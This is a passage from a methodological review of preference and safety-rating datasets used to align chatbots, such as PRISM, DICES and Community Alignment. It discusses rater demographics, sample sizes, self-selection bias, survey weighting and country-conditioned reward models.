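The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) treats several of these fields as especially sensitive. Article 9 prohibits processing personal data that reveal a person's racial or ethnic origin, political opinions, or religious or philosophical beliefs, unless an exception applies. It also covers health and sexual orientation, two subjects on the DICES survey. Age, gender and country of residence are not on the list, so the GDPR's ordinary rules for personal data apply to them if they relate to an identifiable person.

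The two most relevant exceptions are scientific research and explicit consent for a specified purpose. The research exception requires a basis in EU or national law and safeguards such as collecting no more data than necessary. Replacing names with ID numbers counts as a safeguard, but it does not by itself make data anonymous. The GDPR can still apply if someone could reasonably link the records to people.

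All PRISM participants ticked a box to consent after reading that the researchers would publish the data, and they could choose "Prefer not to say" for demographic questions. DICES raters signed a consent form and could also decline to answer. Under the GDPR, people who have given consent must be able to withdraw it at any time. PRISM's consent form limited withdrawal to 14 days after submission, but the researchers separately promise to remove a person's entries from the published dataset within 30 days of verifying their identity. They can't remove entries from copies that others have already downloaded.

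A dataset can contain sensitive information that its survey did not ask for. PRISM's survey left out politics, but a rater who argues with a chatbot about immigration or abortion may reveal their political opinions more fully than they would by ticking a box.

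## Counting raters and languages in each country

Recording raters' nationality is useful only if each country has enough raters. Community Alignment has at least 505 raters in each of its five countries. PRISM's raters live in 37 countries, but 28 of those countries have 18 raters or fewer. The table counts raters by where they live.

| Country | PRISM raters | PRISM comparisons (estimate) | DICES raters | Community Alignment raters | In balanced subset | Community Alignment comparisons (estimate) |
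|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 386 | 7,000 | 80 and 123 | 672 | 350 | 35,000 |
| India | 0 | 0 | 93 | 1,192 | 775 | 64,000 |
| Brazil | 0 | 0 | 0 | 703 | 575 | 31,000 |
| Italy | 13 | 240 | 0 | 531 | 290 | 32,000 |
| France | 12 | 220 | 0 | 505 | 225 | 31,000 |
| United Kingdom | 340 | 6,200 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| South Africa | 86 | 1,600 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| New Zealand | 77 | 1,400 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
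| Australia | 72 | 1,300 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Mexico | 67 | 1,200 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Chile | 65 | 1,200 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Israel | 61 | 1,100 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Canada | 54 | 1,000 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 26 other countries | 266 | 4,800 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The PRISM estimates divide its 27,172 turns evenly among the 1,500 participants. The Community Alignment estimates start from *PALMs* (2026), which trained a separate model for each of the five countries on between 92,348 and 192,696 preference pairs. Each choice among four responses gives three pairs, so the table divides these figures by three. The results add up to 83% of the dataset, so the true counts are probably somewhat higher. The DICES raters judged single responses instead of comparing them, and the column includes raters whom the researchers later removed.

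The balanced subsets of Community Alignment include 2,215 raters. Zhang and colleagues chose them so that the share of each age group, gender and ethnicity was within 5 percentage points of its target, or within 10 for people aged 55 and over in France and Italy. They wanted the raters to resemble each country's users of generative AI rather than its whole adult population.

Balancing a sample means leaving some raters out. In France, it cut the sample from 505 raters to 225, while the number aged 55 or over stayed at about 39. Their share rose from 8% to 17%, but the balanced sample contains no more information about what older French people prefer.

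### The smallest groups

A country with hundreds of raters can still have very few from a particular group. These counts for Community Alignment come from multiplying the published percentages by the number of raters:

| Group | All raters | Balanced subset |
|---|---|---|
| Indigenous people in Brazil | 2 | 2 |
| "Very right-leaning" people in Italy | 9 | 6 |
| People in France with at most secondary education | 33 | 19 |
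| Black people in Brazil | 40 | 40 |
| Foreign nationals in Italy | 64 | 27 |
| Black people in the United States | 80 | 34 |
| Immigrants in France | 104 | 34 |

A researcher studying Black Americans would do better to use all 80 of them and keep the balanced subset for estimating national averages.

Some groups have no count. Community Alignment's ethnicity field for France has two values, immigrant and non-immigrant, so someone born in France to Algerian parents would normally be in the same category as most of the population. Italy's field separates Italians from foreign nationals. India's has Indo-Aryan and Dravidian, which are names of language families, and "other". Researchers cannot use these fields to study caste in India or French citizens of North African descent.

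PRISM has even smaller groups. Among its 1,500 participants, 31 are Muslim and 5 are Hindu, in all countries together.

### Effective sample size

Suppose a researcher wants to know how often people in some country pick the shorter of two responses. The dataset has 30 raters there, with 19 comparisons each (the median in PRISM), or 570 comparisons. If 570 different people had made them, the margin of error would be about 4 percentage points. But someone who likes short responses will tend to pick them repeatedly, so another choice by the same person adds less information than a choice by someone new.

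The within-rater correlation, ρ, measures how consistently each person chooses. At 0, knowing one of a person's choices doesn't help predict their next, and at 1 the person always chooses the same way. If people pick the shorter response half the time overall, a ρ of 0.1 means two choices by the same person match 55% of the time, compared with 50% for choices by different people.

Survey statisticians correct for this with the design effect, where m is the number of comparisons per rater:

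design effect = 1 + (m − 1) × ρ = 1 + 18 × 0.1 = 2.8

effective sample size = 570 / 2.8 ≈ 204

The 570 comparisons therefore give about as much information as one comparison from each of 204 people, and the margin of error is about 7 percentage points instead of 4.

A researcher with the budget for twice as many comparisons could spend it in several ways:

| Raters | Comparisons each | Total | Effective sample size | Margin of error |
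|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | 19 | 570 | 204 | 6.9 points |
| 30 | 38 | 1,140 | 243 | 6.3 points |
| 60 | 19 | 1,140 | 407 | 4.9 points |
| 285 | 4 | 1,140 | 877 | 3.3 points |

Asking the same 30 people for more comparisons barely helps. If the correlation between comparisons by the same rater is 0.1, the effective sample size can't exceed 30 / 0.1 = 300, however many comparisons they make. Adding new raters helps much more, although recruiting and training a person for only four comparisons may be expensive.

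The value of 0.1 for ρ is only an illustration, and the real value depends on the preference. A rater's taste for short responses may be quite stable from one conversation to the next, which would raise ρ. If ρ were 0.3, the original 570 comparisons would be equivalent to only 89 independent ones, with a margin of error of 10 points.

Large datasets also have effective sample sizes much smaller than their number of ratings. With a ρ of 0.1, the 36,400 usable ratings in DICES-350 have an effective sample size of only about 1,000 for estimating how often people call a response unsafe. The 192,696 Indian preference pairs in *PALMs* come from at most 1,192 people, so their effective sample size can't exceed about 12,000 at the same ρ. Extra comparisons from the same raters still help train a reward model because they cover more prompts, but they provide little evidence about whether those raters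 are typical of their country.

Pooling comparisons answers only general questions, such as whether people like short responses. To find out which of two particular answers people in a country prefer, for example about arranged marriage, a researcher has to ask many of them to compare those two answers. If 30 raters each do this once, the margin of error is about 18 percentage points, so a 60% to 40% result doesn't establish which answer the majority prefers.

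### Detecting a difference between two countries

Comparing two countries takes more data than describing one, because both estimates are uncertain. Suppose 50% of people in one country and 60% in another prefer the shorter response. Researchers usually want at least an 80% chance of detecting a real difference (this chance is called statistical power) and at most a 5% chance of a false alarm when there is none. The number of independent choices they need from each country is

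n = 7.85 × (0.5 × 0.5 + 0.6 × 0.4) / 0.1² ≈ 385

The constant 7.85 follows from the 80% and 5% targets. If each rater makes one comparison, the researcher needs 385 raters in each country. If each makes 19 comparisons and ρ is 0.1, the number falls to 385 × 2.8 / 19, or about 57. With 67 comparisons each, the median in Community Alignment, it falls to 44. Adding more comparisons per rater cannot bring it below 39.

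By this standard, Community Alignment is large enough to compare any two of its countries on a general preference. PRISM has at least 57 residents in each of eight countries, but Israel is borderline because about 7% of PRISM participants filled in the survey without having any conversations. With 30 raters in each country and 19 comparisons each, a researcher could reliably detect only differences of about 14 points or more.

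Comparing countries on a single question is much harder. Only the United States has as many as 385 residents in PRISM, and they wrote their own prompts. Community Alignment has 2,582 shared prompts, but the researchers guarantee only ten raters for each. With ten people per country, a difference between two countries would have to exceed 50 points, such as 20% against 80%, to be detectable.

Comparing many countries also produces false positives. PRISM's 37 countries of residence form 666 pairs. If people everywhere had identical preferences, testing every pair at the usual 5% threshold would still produce about 33 "significant" differences on average. A stricter threshold would prevent most of these false positives but require more raters.

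These calculations cover only chance. They assume that the raters are a random sample of their country, which they are not.

### A comparison that DICES is too small for

A dataset can be large enough to answer one question but too small to answer another. In *Annotation alignment*, Movva, Koh and Pierson (2024) asked GPT-4 to rate the safety of the 350 conversations in DICES-350 and compared its ratings with those of 112 human raters. (Aroyo and colleagues removed more raters for poor work and used 104.) When GPT-4 analysed each conversation before rating it, its ratings had a correlation of 0.61 with the share of people who called the conversation unsafe. The correlation was 0.51 for the median human rater and 0.72 for the average of three randomly chosen raters.

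The dataset is large enough for this comparison. When the researchers randomly split the raters into two halves, the halves' average ratings correlated at 0.95, so a different set of raters would have given nearly the same averages.

The researchers then tested whether GPT-4 agrees with some groups more than others. They divided the raters by race and gender into ten groups, averaging about 11 people each. By a standard formula for the reliability of averages, the average ratings of two random groups of ten people would have a correlation of only about 0.77. The researchers calculated GPT-4's correlation with each group's average rating, then shuffled the demographic labels 5,000 times to get the range of correlations for random groups of the same size. All ten real correlations fell within that range.

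This does not show that GPT-4 suits every group equally well. For Latina women, the random range was 0.44 to 0.64, so the model could fit them noticeably worse than other groups without the test detecting it. Movva and colleagues conclude that the dataset is too small to settle the question.

Individuals within a group also varied a great deal. The standard deviation of raters' correlations with GPT-4 was 0.107 overall and ranged from 0.075 to 0.132 within the groups. A person's race and gender therefore did little to predict how closely GPT-4 matched their judgements.

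The researchers also asked GPT-4 to predict which of two racial groups would find a conversation more unsafe. Its predictions had almost no correlation with the measured differences. GPT-4 may have been unable to predict how the groups differed, but noise in the groups' averages would have weakened the correlation even for a good predictor.

Other work has found differences between groups. *Robustness and Confounders in the Demographic Alignment of LLMs with Human Perceptions* (2024) used several datasets instead of one, and reports that GPT-4o, Gemini and Llama matched White people's judgements of offensiveness and hate speech better than Black people's. On DICES itself, three models failed *AltRA-Test* in the Latine group. But that group has only 22 raters, and the test differs from Movva and colleagues', so the result doesn't settle their question either.

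### Missing countries, languages and people

The three datasets include raters living in only three of the world's ten most populous countries: India, the United States and Brazil. None live in China, Indonesia, Pakistan, Nigeria, Bangladesh, Russia or Ethiopia. For most of these seven countries, PRISM includes a few raters who were born there and have since left, such as four from China and three from Pakistan. No rater in any of the datasets lives in an Arabic-speaking country, and only two were born in one (Kuwait and Sudan).

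The languages are even less varied. PRISM is 98.8% English, counting both participants' and models' texts. Language-detection software labelled only 175 of the participants' 38,183 texts as Spanish, although 150 participants lived in Mexico, Chile or Spain. The true number may be lower, because Kirk and colleagues found many false positives among the texts the software marked as non-English. DICES is only in English.

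Community Alignment adds French, Italian, Portuguese and Hindi. Hindi has less data than India's large number of raters suggests. Americans made about 18% of the comparisons, according to the estimates above, but 34% of the dataset is in English. The other 16% in English must come mainly from Indians, so about 17% of the dataset is in Hindi, or roughly half of India's comparisons. None of the three datasets has a substantial amount of Chinese, Arabic, Bengali, Russian, Indonesian, Japanese or Swahili.

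The datasets have few older raters in the countries they cover. PRISM has 106 participants aged 65 or over (7%). Community Alignment puts everyone aged 55 or over in one group, which makes up 4% of raters in India, 8% in Brazil and 12% in the United States. The published age groups cover only 88% of French raters, so some may be missing from the counts.

People with little education are even rarer. Only 19 PRISM participants had no schooling beyond primary school. In Community Alignment, people with no more than a secondary education make up 15% of the Indian sample, although they are the large majority of Indian adults. Half of the French raters had at least some postgraduate education. The balanced subsets don't correct this, because Zhang and colleagues found education the hardest trait to balance and left it out.

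None of the three datasets has a published breakdown of urban and rural raters. This matters most in India, where the majority of people live in rural areas. A reward model trained on Indian raters could mostly reflect the preferences of young, educated people in cities, and readers could not tell from the published counts.

### What other datasets add

Few other datasets record the information needed to fill these gaps. For *Quantifying the Salience of Geo-Cultural Values for Pluralistic Safety Alignment*, researchers searched for safety datasets that included both raters' demographics and a geographic detail such as country of birth. They found 1,062 candidates, of which only eight qualified. PRISM and DICES were among them, and three of the others cover countries that those two lack:

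| Dataset | Raters | Countries | What people judged | Ratings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| D3CODE | 4,309 | 21 | Offensiveness of about 4,600 comments | 153,300 |
| CREHate | About 1,000 | Australia, UK, US, Singapore, South Africa | Toxicity of about 1,600 posts | 41,700 |
| Severity | About 1,400 | Brazil, Egypt, India, Indonesia, Philippines, Turkey, US, Vietnam | Severity of 66 kinds of harmful content | 49,000 |

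D3CODE, which appeared earlier as D3, has the best coverage. It averages about 205 raters per country and balances age and gender within each region. But its comments are in English, and like DICES, it contains no preference pairs.

The researchers also used these datasets to test whether covering more cultures matters. They sorted countries into zones with similar values and history. In six of the eight datasets, a rater's zone helped predict their ratings even after accounting for age, gender and, where available, ethnicity. The effect was small, as adding the zone reduced the remaining differences between raters by about 5% in D3CODE and 1% in PRISM.

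They then divided countries into four groups by the two Inglehart–Welzel dimensions and looked for items that only one group would consider unsafe. In most of the datasets, about 10% of items were like this. For example, all five raters from traditional, self-expression countries found a comment attacking the Roman Catholic Church offensive, but none of the eight from secular, self-expression countries did. The 10% figure is uncertain because groups could have as few as three ratings, and it fell to about 3% under a stricter threshold.

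OpenAssistant covers preferences between chatbot responses in far more languages than Community Alignment does. In 2023, more than 13,000 volunteers contributed about 161,000 messages in 35 languages and about 461,000 ratings to this open project. Most of the data is in English and Spanish, so it is especially useful for Spanish. But it doesn't record where volunteers live, so a developer cannot separate preferences in Mexico from those in Spain or Argentina.

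CARE (2025) contains native speakers' judgements of more than 30,000 responses to about 3,500 questions on Chinese, Arab and Japanese culture. It covers two of the largest missing languages, but "Arab" does not identify a single country, and preferring correct facts about a culture is different from preferring a style or a set of values.

*INDOPREF* (Wiyono, Anugraha and colleagues, 2025) covers Indonesian, which has over 200 million speakers. It contains 4,099 preference pairs on 522 prompts that native speakers wrote or adapted. Two groups of native speakers rated five responses to each prompt for relevance and fluency and picked a favourite. The groups agreed almost perfectly on relevance, with a Krippendorff's alpha of 0.965, far higher than the values for safety in DICES. The instructions included example ratings, and some prompts involved maths or coding, where a response is either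 right or wrong. The dataset can help a model write good Indonesian, but it offers little evidence about what Indonesians disagree on. Wiyono and colleagues acknowledge that they had few annotators, from a narrow demographic range.

New releases in 2026 have not filled the largest gaps. The follow-up to PRISM adds judgements but no new raters. *compar:IA* (2026) describes a public website run by the French government, where visitors compare chatbots' responses and vote for the better one. The site's data is mostly in French. The team plans to expand to European languages with little existing data and aims for tens of thousands of votes in each. It may later collect information about the voters, such as broad user categories, but this would be optional.

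PLURAL, by Agarwal and colleagues, covers many of the missing countries by using existing surveys instead of recruiting raters. It draws on the Integrated Values Survey, which combines face-to-face interviews with 156,658 people in 92 countries, and selects 100 people from each of 20 countries, including China, Russia, Venezuela, Kyrgyzstan and Zimbabwe. Language models turned each person's answers into imaginary requests for advice, each with a response that person would supposedly prefer and one they would reject. This produced about 500,000 synthetic preference pairs, all in English.

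Those pairs represent the views of 2,000 people, none of whom read the responses. In simulations, samples of 100 closely matched each country's mix of sex, age and education. But at that sample size, the margin of error for a country's answer to a single survey question is about 10 points. The researchers generated five scenarios from the same answers, which doesn't reduce that margin.

The synthetic pairs preserve national differences. A simple classifier given each person's synthetic preferences identified which of five countries the person came from 78% of the time, compared with 89% for the original survey answers and 20% for guessing. Some of the classifier's accuracy on the synthetic preferences could reflect stereotypes, because the language models were also given each person's demographic profile.

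The researchers asked 176 people in India, Brazil and Japan to judge models trained on PLURAL. They had wanted to do the same in Malaysia and Zimbabwe, but Prolific did not have enough participants there.

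## Finding and correcting self-selection

Raters are volunteers, and people who volunteer to rate chatbots differ from people who don't. The calculations in the previous section don't account for this, because they treat raters as a random sample of their country. Self-selection can happen at six stages: a person has to be online, join the platform, understand the language of the task, accept the task, pass the quality checks and finish.

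Modest differences at each stage multiply. Suppose 30% of a country's adults are graduates, and graduates are 45% more likely than other people to get through each stage. The country has 0.43 graduates for every non-graduate. After six stages, the ratio among raters is

0.43 × 1.45⁶ ≈ 4

so 80% of the raters are graduates. Community Alignment ended up with a similar share. In each of its five countries, 74–82% of raters had completed some form of post-secondary education.

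### Being online and joining a platform

In the average Latin American country in 2020, only 66% of people said they used the internet. The rest can't join an online platform. PRISM also excluded people whose only internet connection was a phone, even if they used a chatbot every day, because its software required a laptop or desktop computer.

*Exciting, Useful, Worrying, Futuristic* (2020) surveyed attitudes to AI in eight countries using online panels, groups of people who have agreed to answer surveys over time. It describes such panels as broadly representative where most people have access to technology. They are less representative elsewhere, and in developing countries they tend to include too many city dwellers.

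Leaving out offline people is an error only if the raters are supposed to represent them. Zhang and colleagues wanted Community Alignment to resemble users of generative AI, all of whom are online. Other researchers narrow the target population because their panel can't reach everyone. *A Survey of Scam Exposure, Victimization, Types, Vectors, and Reporting* (2024) covered 12 countries. Its samples were meant to match the adult population in ten of them, but only adults who use the internet in Mexico and one other country. A sample that matches internet users well can still be a poor guide to the country as a whole.

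Most internet users have never joined a platform for paid research. PRISM recruited 61 of the 272 eligible Prolific workers in Israel and 65 of the 416 in Chile. Quotas can change which members of the pool take part, but they can't make the pool more typical.

PRISM's participants were also unusually familiar with language models. Kirk and colleagues report that 84% had already used them, either directly or inside another product, although the survey took place only a year after ChatGPT's release. Some participants said they had come across the models in other studies on Prolific, so being on the platform may change what raters are used to. Someone who has never used a chatbot might react differently to a long bulleted list or a refusal.

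For DICES, comparing the recruitment targets with the raters recruited shows which groups were hard to find. Aroyo and colleagues wanted 120 raters for the smaller set, with equal numbers in every combination of three age groups and four ethnic groups, or 40 people per age group and 30 per ethnic group. By their count, they recruited 56 people from Generation Z but only 31 from Generation X or older, and only 22 Latine raters.

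### Language and the decision to take part

PRISM requires participants to speak fluent English, which excludes most people in many countries, and to live in the country where they were born, which excludes migrants. The birthplace requirement reduced Prolific's overall pool of fluent English speakers by only 10%, but it halved the Swiss pool and cut the pool for the combined Asian study from 196 people to 32.

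Community Alignment let most raters read responses in their own language, but the platform still screened them for some knowledge of English. Zhang and colleagues suspect that this screening made it harder to recruit less educated people in countries where English isn't widely spoken.

People who qualify for a rating task can still decline it. PRISM's consent form described about an hour of work with AI models and warned of possible biased or harmful language, so anyone who dislikes AI had an easy reason to decline. DICES raters learned before signing up that people had written the conversations to provoke the chatbot. Those who find offensive material most upsetting were probably the most likely to decline, and without their ratings the conversations would seem safer than the wider public would judge them.

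Zhang and colleagues give the most detailed account of this stage. They hired raters through a data-labelling platform that paid $28 to $90 an hour, depending on the person's country and education, while PRISM paid £9. The platform could usually invite the right mix of people, but some groups were less likely to do the work. The researchers aimed for equal numbers of men and women, yet 69% of the Indian raters were men. People over 55 struggled with the software, needed help by live video call, and often submitted work that was late or incomplete.

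After a first wave of recruitment from 10 April to 5 May 2025, the researchers tried to correct the imbalance with a second, from 19 September to 7 October, that targeted under-represented groups. The figures for Indian men and for graduates include both waves, so the second wave did not solve the problem. It also complicates comparisons between groups, because if most of a group's raters joined in the autumn, a difference between that group and others could reflect something else that changed between the waves. A reward model could then learn the effect of the recruitment wave instead of the group's preferences.

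### Quality checks and unfinished work

Every Community Alignment rater first completed ten practice conversations. About 9% of these tasks were attention tests, in which only one response was relevant to the prompt. If the prompt asked for a school essay, the other responses might be a recipe, a joke and advice on booking a cruise. Anyone who failed two tests had to leave. Auditors also checked samples of raters' written reasons for careless answers, copied text and signs of AI use. In total, the researchers removed more than 350 people. That is about 9% of everyone who started, if the final count of 3,603 excludes them.

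The attention tests are unlikely to exclude people for having unusual opinions, because the test questions have a correct answer. The audits are riskier because raters had to explain their choices in English, so a careful rater in Brazil who writes English poorly could look careless. DICES had a higher removal rate in its smaller set, at 15%, and the removals were uneven by age, gender and ethnicity. The published counts imply that 22% of millennials were removed, compared with 13% of everyone else.

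In PRISM, 104 people completed the survey but had no conversations. Another 150 had conversations but are missing from the balanced subset that Kirk and colleagues used for their rankings, because they did not complete a conversation of every type.

Raters also choose how much work to do. The median rater in Community Alignment completed 26 conversations, but one person completed 249. If a developer weights all preference pairs equally in training, that person has nearly ten times as much influence as the median rater. Giving every rater the same total weight removes this imbalance, but not the ones from earlier stages.

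### How far PRISM's samples were from the census

PRISM used census-matched samples in the United States and the United Kingdom to try to control some of this self-selection, but the samples did not match the census exactly. Kirk and colleagues give three reasons. The cyberattacks led Prolific to fill some places twice. Prolific also matched each trait separately, so a sample could have the right shares of women and Asian people but no Asian women of a certain age. When a place took too long to fill, as often happens with people over 65, Prolific gave it to someone from another group.

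To measure the gaps, the researchers compared the share of each combination of age, gender and ethnicity with the census. They included only participants who were in the balanced subset and whose answers fitted the census categories, which left 283 people in the UK and 297 in the US. The UK sample was fairly close to the census, although it had too many white people aged 55–64 and too few aged 65 or over. The US sample had too many white and middle-aged people and too few in the "Other" category, which included Hispanic, Indigenous and Middle Eastern participants.

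The researchers tried to fix this by resampling from their existing participants, aiming for 300 people in each country. For each combination of traits, they took as many people as the census called for, or everyone available if there weren't enough. Because of the shortages, they ended up with 243 people in the UK and 230 in the US. The largest remaining gaps were about 7 percentage points, or roughly 16 people in samples of this size.

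Together, the rebalanced samples contain only 473 of the original 727 participants, so they are more likely to be unrepresentative on unmatched traits.

### Weighting raters to match a population

Post-stratification corrects an imbalance without discarding anyone. It gives each rater a weight equal to their group's share of the population divided by its share of the raters. Suppose 500 raters in a country choose between responses A and B:

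| | Graduates | Non-graduates |
|---|---|---|
| Number of raters | 400 | 100 |
| Share of raters | 80% | 20% |
| Share of population | 30% | 70% |
| Weight | 0.30 / 0.80 = 0.375 | 0.70 / 0.20 = 3.5 |
| Share who prefer A | 60% | 40% |

The unweighted and weighted estimates of support for A are

unweighted: 0.8 × 0.60 + 0.2 × 0.40 = 0.56

weighted: 0.3 × 0.60 + 0.7 × 0.40 = 0.46

Weighting moves the estimate by 10 points and changes the winner. A developer can use the same weights to train a reward model by multiplying the training loss on each rater's choices by that rater's weight.

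The correction makes the estimate less precise, because 70% of it now depends on only 100 people. Hadfield and Konya (2026), in *The Global Representativeness Index*, give a formula for the loss. Where p is a group's share of the raters and q is its share of the population, the design effect is the sum of q²/p over all groups:

0.3² / 0.8 + 0.7² / 0.2 = 0.11 + 2.45 = 2.56

The 500 raters therefore provide about as much information as a random sample of 500 / 2.56 ≈ 195 people. The margin of error rises from about 4 points to 7, so the weighted result of 46% no longer shows which response the majority prefers. If each rater makes several comparisons, this loss of precision adds to the loss from repeated choices by the same rater.

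Non-graduates account for 2.45 of the design effect of 2.56, because there are so few of them that each one's choice must stand for many people's. The extra graduates waste money but add little to the design effect. If non-graduates made up only 10% of the raters, the design effect would be 5, and the 500 raters would be worth 100. A careless click by a non-graduate would then count 21 times as much as one by a graduate.

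### What weighting can't repair

Neither drawing a balanced sample nor weighting can represent a group with no raters. When Kirk and colleagues rebalanced PRISM, for example, they had no Asian women aged 45–54 to draw on. A researcher can merge such a group with a similar one, but that assumes the two groups have the same preferences.

A less visible failure occurs when the raters in a group differ from the rest of that group. Suppose that all 100 non-graduates in the example already use chatbots, because people who don't use them never joined the platform. In the whole population, only a quarter of non-graduates use chatbots. Among those who don't, support for A is 20% instead of 40%. The true figures are then

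non-graduates: 0.25 × 0.40 + 0.75 × 0.20 = 0.25

whole country: 0.3 × 0.60 + 0.7 × 0.25 = 0.355

The weighted estimate of 46% is still about 10 points too high, though it is closer than the unweighted 56%. Weighting can also make an estimate worse. If 80% of the missing non-graduates preferred A, the true figure for the country would be 67%, so the unweighted estimate would be 11 points too low and the weighted one 21 points too low. Recruiting another 5,000 people from the same platform would narrow the margin of error but would not correct the bias.

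PRISM recorded whether participants had used language models, so a researcher could add this trait to the weights if a national survey had asked the same question at about the same time. But 84% of participants said they had used one. If the share was the same in Chile, only about ten people in the Chilean sample did not say so.

### How online panels differ from populations in Latin America

Much of the research on online panels concerns the United States and Western Europe. In 2020 and 2021, researchers ran nine surveys through a large commercial provider in Argentina, Brazil, Chile, Colombia, Mexico and Peru, and compared the participants with each country's census. For each trait, they took the most common answer in the population and measured the gap between its share of the sample and its share of the population. The average gap was 8.75 percentage points, nearly twice as large as in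 similar research in the United States. The samples overrepresented affluent people.

The researchers then weighted the participants by gender, age, education and region. Overall, the weighting did not significantly reduce the errors, and in some surveys it increased them. One reason is that the provider had few panel members with little education, and in some countries it had none at the lowest education level.

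PRISM's samples in Mexico and Chile and Community Alignment's in Brazil may have similar errors, although those raters came from other platforms. The errors could well be larger, since those platforms also required English. The six countries are among the wealthier in the region, and the researchers expected panels in poorer countries to do worse.

### Other ways to recruit

A probability panel starts from a list that covers nearly the whole population, such as a register of residents or addresses. The organisers choose people at random and contact them by post or in person, so nobody can volunteer. But people can still refuse, and most do. In *Data Quality in Estimates from Probability-Based Online Panels*, Ivanovska, Bosnjak and Vehovar (2026) cite an average recruitment rate below 20%. They combined 44 studies from 12 countries and found an average relative bias of 23%. An error of that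 size would turn a true figure of 20% into an estimate of about 15% or 25%. Errors were larger for questions on highly sensitive topics.

That number can't be compared directly with the 8.75 points in Latin America, because the two measures differ and small errors on rare behaviours produce a very large relative bias. Direct comparisons are more useful. *A critical review of studies investigating the quality of data* (Callegaro, Villar and colleagues, 2014) found that all online panels differed from reliable population figures, but the largest comparisons showed bigger differences for volunteer panels.

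For a matched sample, like the one YouGov recruited for Zhang and colleagues' survey of 15,000 people, the company selects panel members who together resemble the population on several traits. But these people have still chosen to join a panel. In Argentina, Brazil and Mexico, the Latin American researchers tested a form of matching against the provider's usual method. Matching reduced the average error on a set of household survey questions from 8.7 points to 7.2, but made no significant difference on census traits.

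| Method | Cost | Main remaining bias |
|---|---|---|
| Crowdwork platform | About £10 per participant in PRISM | Only people who joined the platform and chose the task |
| Matched sample from a volunteer panel | About six weeks of fieldwork in the Latin American test, compared with one or two for the usual method | Differences between volunteers and others with the same recorded traits |
| Probability panel | More than a volunteer panel, less than a new probability survey each time | Refusals; few or no such panels in many countries |
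| Local recruitment in person | Wages, travel and equipment for interviewers | Refusals, and self-selection if recruiters accept volunteers |

Local recruitment can reach people with no internet connection and no English, because an interviewer can bring a tablet and explain the task in a local language. Some probability panels reach them too, by giving offline households a device or internet access and running surveys in the national language. In-person interviews would be very expensive for the hundreds of thousands of comparisons a reward model might need. It would be cheaper to collect most of the data online and ask a few hundred randomly chosen people in each country to judge some of the same responses. Community Alignment's shared prompts would suit this well. The difference between the two groups' choices would directly estimate the bias from self-selection, without requiring researchers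 to know which traits caused it.

### Checks that users of a dataset can run

Someone who only downloads a dataset can begin by comparing its raters with the census. Hadfield and Konya's index is 1 minus half the sum of the absolute differences between p and q. In the example with too many graduates, it is

1 − ½ × (|0.8 − 0.3| + |0.2 − 0.7|) = 0.5

which means that half of the raters would have to change groups to match the population. It is important to check combinations of traits. Hadfield and Konya applied the index to Global Dialogues, a survey of attitudes to AI with about 1,000 participants in each round. It scored 0.99 for gender and 0.60 for country, but only 0.34 for the combination of country, gender and age. The highest score a sample of 1,000 could achieve on that combination is about 0.79.

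Traits that played no part in selecting raters are a better test, because quotas alone can't explain a match with the population on those traits. Zhang and colleagues recorded political orientation but did not match on it. Only 9% of their Italian raters described themselves as right-leaning, while 27% said left-leaning. Many others declined to answer or rejected the labels, but only 17% of those who placed themselves on the scale were on the right. In Italy's 2022 general election, the right-wing coalition won about 44% of the vote. Describing oneself as right-leaning isn't the same as voting for that coalition, but the gap is too large to ignore. Balancing the sample by age, gender and ethnicity raised the right-leaning share only from 9% to 10%.

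Users of PRISM can compare participants' religion, marital status and employment with national surveys, one country at a time. They can also compare the 104 people who stopped after the survey with those who went on to talk to the models, since the dataset includes the dropouts' profiles and stated preferences. If the two groups differ clearly, people who never started may differ even more from those who continued. Finding no clear difference wouldn't rule out self-selection, because even the people who dropped out had joined Prolific and accepted the task.

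Finally, a user can calculate how different the missing people would need to be to overturn a result. Suppose 60% of raters in a country prefer response A, and the user believes that the raters resemble about 40% of the country's adults. The majority of all adults would prefer B if support for A among the other 60% was below

(0.50 − 0.4 × 0.60) / 0.6 = 0.43

On a question about religion or family, support for A could plausibly be 60% among raters and 43% among everyone else, so the user would need evidence from people outside the platform before calling A the country's preference. If 90% of raters preferred A, support among everyone else would have to be below 23% for A to lose its national majority.

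## Training a reward model to predict one country's preferences

In a country-conditioned reward model, the Bradley–Terry formula becomes

P(A preferred to B | country c) = σ(r(A, c) − r(B, c))

In the earlier example, 80% of people in one country and 30% in another prefer A. A's score can now be 1.39 higher than the other score in the first country, since σ(1.39) = 0.80, and 0.85 lower in the second, since σ(−0.85) = 0.30. The global reward model had to use a gap of 1.10 for both countries.

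A rater's country matters only if it changes how two responses compare. If a model learns that Chileans score everything half a point higher, the half point is added to both scores and cancels out. The model has to learn something more specific, such as that length counts for less in Chile. Similarly, Raj fitted a separate line to each PRISM participant's scores and proves that an upward-sloping line can't change which of two responses scores higher. Accuracy on pairs was 68.3% with or without these lines.

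### What each approach needs

The simplest approach is to write the country into the prompt ("The user lives in Chile") and train one model on everyone's data. The model can then learn what makes a response good in general from all the data, and needs each country's data only to learn how preferences there differ. This works best when people in different countries have judged similar prompts, because otherwise the model may learn to rely on the topic instead of the stated country.

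Adding a group label to the prompt of an already trained reward model is much less promising. Yang (2025), in *Reward Model Perspectives*, tried this with American demographic groups and seven public reward models, including some from OpenAssistant. The prompt described the group through a short biography, an instruction to answer as one of its members, or a survey-style question and answer. Yang compared the models' scores for possible answers to opinion questions with the answers members of the group had given. The descriptions had very small effects, and most models matched the group better without them, probably because they hadn't been trained to use such descriptions.

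A developer can also train a separate model for each country. This needs the most data, because no model learns from another country's raters. Community Alignment is large enough for this, but PRISM has only about 1,200 comparisons from Chile.

When a country has few preference pairs, a developer can fine-tune (continue training) a global reward model on them. The global model has already been trained to score relevant responses above irrelevant ones. The fine-tuned model may learn the preferences of a few dozen raters rather than those of their country, or it may memorise individual pairs. *What do Reward Models Memorize?* (2026) investigates memorisation using PRISM and Community Alignment.

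Statisticians have a standard way to decide how far an estimate based on little data should move away from the global one. Raj used it for individual raters, but it applies equally well to countries:

country's share of the weight = V_between / (V_between + V_error)

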